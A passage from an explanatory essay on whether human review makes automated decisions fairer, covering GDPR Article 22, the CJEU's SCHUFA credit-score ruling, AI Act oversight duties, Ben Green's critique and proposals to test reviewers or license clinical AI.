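- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same protections. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

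Under these exceptions, national law could authorise the benefits office to refuse rent claims automatically. The woman with the holiday pay could then get a refusal the same evening and would have to ask for a person to look at it. The apparent ban on AI-only decisions would then allow a system in which a person reviews her claim only on appeal, and few people might appeal, as in Michigan.

### When is a credit score a decision?

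SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

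The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. To qualify, it had to be a decision, be solely automated, and have legal or similarly significant effects.

The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the second condition was easy to meet. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. Because the score plays a "determining role", SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates the score.

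The CJEU was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask about the score, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it and the bank generally doesn't have the information to do so.

The judgment makes credit scores unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores, not their calculation. The judgment also depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, explains that the CJEU took its account of this behavior from the Wiesbaden court. If lenders often departed from a low score, the same score might not count as a decision.

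### The clerk who always accepts the score

If a lender's clerk reads every score and always accepts it, her presence changes nothing for the company that calculates the score, because that company has made a decision before she opens the file.

The judgment leaves the question open for the lender. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that human involvement doesn't matter if people almost always follow the score. This goes a little further than the CJEU did, because the case was about SCHUFA's duties, not the lender's.

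In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organisation can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Having someone routinely apply an automatic result without any real influence on it doesn't count as human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in 2023. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a 2026 article from the German news site Netzpolitik, describes how four drivers lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged possible fraud. In three of the cases, the court found that Uber had not proved meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

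By that standard, Article 22 still applies to a lender whose clerk sees only the score or isn't allowed to depart from it. The answer is less clear if the clerk reads the payslips and is free to approve the loan, but agrees with every low score because the scores are reliable. The lender could show that a person made the decision. But the company that produced the score might still be making an automated decision, because a low score would almost always lead to a refusal.

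The lender's overall rate of agreement with the score can also be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them have low scores. The clerk refuses 198 of those 200. She also refuses 200 of the 800 people with good scores, because their incomes are too low. The lender could truthfully report that she disagrees with the score in about a fifth of all cases, yet she refuses 99 per cent of applicants with low scores.

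The benefits office runs its own system, so it doesn't have the gap between two companies that concerned the CJEU. But under the Amsterdam test, it would struggle to show that a caseworker with 45 seconds for each letter had enough information to overturn the system's refusal, even if she had full authority to do so.

### Has the EU changed Article 22?

The EU had not amended Article 22 by late November 2026, but a proposal to do so is under negotiation. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission presented in November 2025.

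The main change the Commission proposes is to the contract exception. At present, someone can argue that automation wasn't necessary because a person could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough by itself. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, summarised in the Netzpolitik article, Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec conclude that this would have strengthened Uber's position against the drivers. They also expect employers to gain more grounds for refusing workers' requests for their own data. Drivers have used such requests to find out how Uber's systems treat them.

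National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted some of this. An early Council draft dropped the plan to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an account of the talks by the campaign group EDRi. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, keeps the wording of a right "not to be subject" to automated decisions, but its preamble still seems to let an organisation automate a decision that a person could have made.

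The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that talks can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own. The Parliament may also want to keep strong protections. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two of its committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions.

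### What must an overseer be able to do?

The AI Act takes the second approach. It classes AI as "high-risk" if organisations use it for purposes such as deciding on benefits, choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists five things that the overseer must be able to do. Earlier cases and experiments show how each can go wrong:

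| What the overseer must be able to do | Where people had difficulty |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | Staff at the child-welfare hotline corrected many wrong scores but apparently never noticed the software fault |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Doctors with 20 hours of AI training scored lower when some of ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors |
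| Interpret the output correctly | Radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses often followed a wrong one |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Some Polish job advisers had this power on paper, but their managers forbade them to use it |
| Intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | Uber's self-driving car warned its operator 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian |

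Developers must build some oversight measures into the system and can leave others to the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, that organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds less protection if both people misread the same blurred photograph.

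Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but doesn't set a minimum catch rate or a maximum false override rate. A benefits office could train its caseworkers, give them a clear interface and let them reject any recommendation, but they could still miss most of the wrongful refusals. The office might then satisfy every item on the list while protecting few claimants.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add that the Act gives too little guidance on how an organisation should arrange oversight, and none on how long a person should spend on it. The Act also relies on transparency and explanations, which can lead people to trust the AI too much. They conclude that the Act only partly supports its aims for human oversight.

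These requirements for overseers were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. It adopted that part on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. A benefits claimant who gets an automatic refusal before 2 December 2027 can rely on Article 22 but not on Article 14.

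### The UK, the United States and Australia

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can fully automate most of their significant decisions about people. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

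A clerk who approves everything doesn't count as meaningful human involvement under the UK's Act. But organisations now have less reason to employ such a clerk, because they can lawfully automate most decisions without one. Under this rule, organisations could become more honest about who makes their decisions, and people could make fewer of them.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states have their own rules. A California law in force since January 2025 forbids state-regulated health insurers to let AI refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The law doesn't cover staff targets like those in the nH Predict dispute, and such targets could influence which cases reach the doctor.

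California's privacy regulations are more detailed. They took effect in January 2026, though businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must review it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The hotline staff would have passed this test easily. The test doesn't cover how much time the person needs, or whether her employer may punish her for disagreeing with the output.

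In Australia, the Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and began consulting on a framework in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information.

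Disclosure would help people who don't know that a program was involved, but only if they read privacy policies. It would have done little for people who received a Robodebt letter, because they needed somebody to stop averaging their income.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, thinks many such rules make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two problems.

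Green first objects that people can't do what the policies demand of them, and that requiring their involvement to be "meaningful" doesn't change this. People struggle to tell good advice from bad, and their corrections can introduce new errors or biases.

His second objection, which builds on the first, is that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose critics discover that the benefits office wants to buy a system that often refuses valid claims. The office promises that no claim will be refused without a caseworker's approval, and the critics give up. If she then corrects only one wrongful refusal in five, the promise has allowed the purchase to go ahead while most wrongful refusals stand. Without the promise, the office might have had to fix the system or abandon it.

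Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that type of decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For Robodebt, such a review should have started with whether averaging was lawful, a question that could be answered without investigating individual debts.

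Much of the later evidence, including the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, supports Green's first objection. But people sometimes do provide useful oversight, as the hotline staff did, so there is good reason to test each arrangement, as Green wants.

His second objection is plausible but much harder to test, because we can't observe which systems agencies would have abandoned if they couldn't promise a human reviewer. His remedy could also fail, because an agency determined to save money can write a favourable justification. Australian officials concealed legal problems with Robodebt for years. The review would need people independent and expert enough to challenge what the agency tells them.

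### The moral crumple zone

The person meant to be the safeguard can also end up taking the blame when an automated system fails. Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, calls a human operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The EDPS, quoting her, notes that blaming the operator protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person.

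The Uber crash of 2018 may be an example. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She bore some of the blame, but Uber had designed both her job and the software that failed to give her a useful warning.

A caseworker's approval could have the same effect. If a newspaper finds that the benefits office refused hundreds of valid claims, the office can point to her name on every refusal letter. The record shows only that she agreed, even though the office chose the system and set her workload.

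The EDPS recommends that organisations avoid using human oversight in this way. A law could help by keeping the organisation liable for the outcome whether or not an employee approved it. The organisation would then gain nothing from the employee's signature, and would have more reason to give reviewers enough time. It could still privately discipline a reviewer, who would therefore also need some protection at work.

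### Why require a person who doesn't improve accuracy?

One can defend these laws even if reviewers do not reduce errors. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be held liable. Assigning oversight to a person makes it easier to establish who should answer for an unfair result. They also hope that people will bring empathy to decisions, as when a teacher learns that a failing student is looking after younger siblings.

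On this view, the woman with the holiday pay benefits even if caseworkers make as many mistakes as the AI, because she can ask someone why the office refused her claim, explain what the payment was for, and get a new decision.

But the argument doesn't show that someone must review every file before a decision takes effect. An organisation is a legal person even if its software isn't, so the law can hold the benefits office responsible for everything the system does. A well-staffed appeals team could give reasons and hear the claimant's side, if claimants know about it and the office delays any harm until they have had a chance to respond.

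A named person also needs the information behind a decision to explain it. Banks had employees who could talk to an applicant about a refused loan, but they generally lacked the information behind the SCHUFA score. The CJEU gave OQ a stronger claim to an explanation by extending the duties to SCHUFA, which had that information.

The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of "meaningful" oversight. California's definition depends on whether the reviewer has the necessary understanding, information and authority. The EDPS defines it as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A careful caseworker who introduces as many errors as she corrects could meet California's definition but not the EDPS's. Lawmakers who want people to receive reasons and a hearing can require a procedure, but those who want fewer errors have to require evidence that review reduces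 them.

### Testing the person and the system together

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, urged lawmakers to admit that human oversight can't always work. Its author wanted developers of high-risk systems to have to run randomised trials to test whether people use good advice and correct bad advice. The author also argued that if people couldn't prevent a system from causing or worsening bias, nobody should introduce it in that form. The article cited a new experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

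The EU's final Act does not require these trials. They would fit into its existing checks, since developers must already show that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before selling it. A trial would also have to cover the workplace, because the same software may be safe with a caseworker who handles 20 claims a day and unsafe with one who handles 600. A developer's trial therefore can't fully replace a test by the office that uses the system.

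The test has to be fairly large. The caseworker described earlier has a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 3 per cent, and the AI she works with is wrong 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 claims, she would correct about 20 decisions and wrongly change about 28. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the office wouldn't know whether she was helping. In 10,000 claims, she would correct about 200 and wrongly change about 285, which would make it clear that she was adding more errors than she corrected.

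Planting errors would make the test quicker, but the result might be too optimistic. People find common errors more easily than rare ones, as the experiment with luggage pictures showed. If planting makes one recommendation in five wrong, the caseworker may catch a much larger share of the errors than she would in her normal work, where one in 20 is wrong. The office could plant fewer errors and accept a longer test.

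The office also can't decide from a failed test whether to drop the AI or the caseworker. It needs to know how well each performs without the other. Blocking every system that leaves some bias in place could harm claimants if caseworkers are more biased without the system.

### Licensing the AI

Medicine may be the first field in which a regulator has to decide whether AI can work without a human reviewer. In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* a licence for autonomous clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel publicly disagreed that August about what doctors add to AI, so people with different views on that question can still want a formal route to approval.

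Doctors qualify for a licence through exams and supervised practice, and the authorities can withdraw it. Under a comparable system for AI, a regulator would review how often the software harms patients and decide whether that rate is acceptable for the task. This review would be the main check, so patients would depend less on a tired doctor catching each error.

A licence should cover only the task the software has been shown to do well. The AI that screened diabetic patients for eye damage, for example, should not get a licence to treat diabetes. Approval would also need to lapse or come under review when conditions change, as they did for Google's mammography system. A developer may replace its model within months, so approval may not be able to last for years as a doctor's licence can.

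A licence would not by itself give patients a human judgement, so people who think society owes patients one would still object. But it would make the moral crumple zone harder to create. If licensed software missed a tumour on a scan that no doctor had reviewed, the clinic and the developer would have no reviewer to blame, and the law would have to specify which of them owed the patient compensation.
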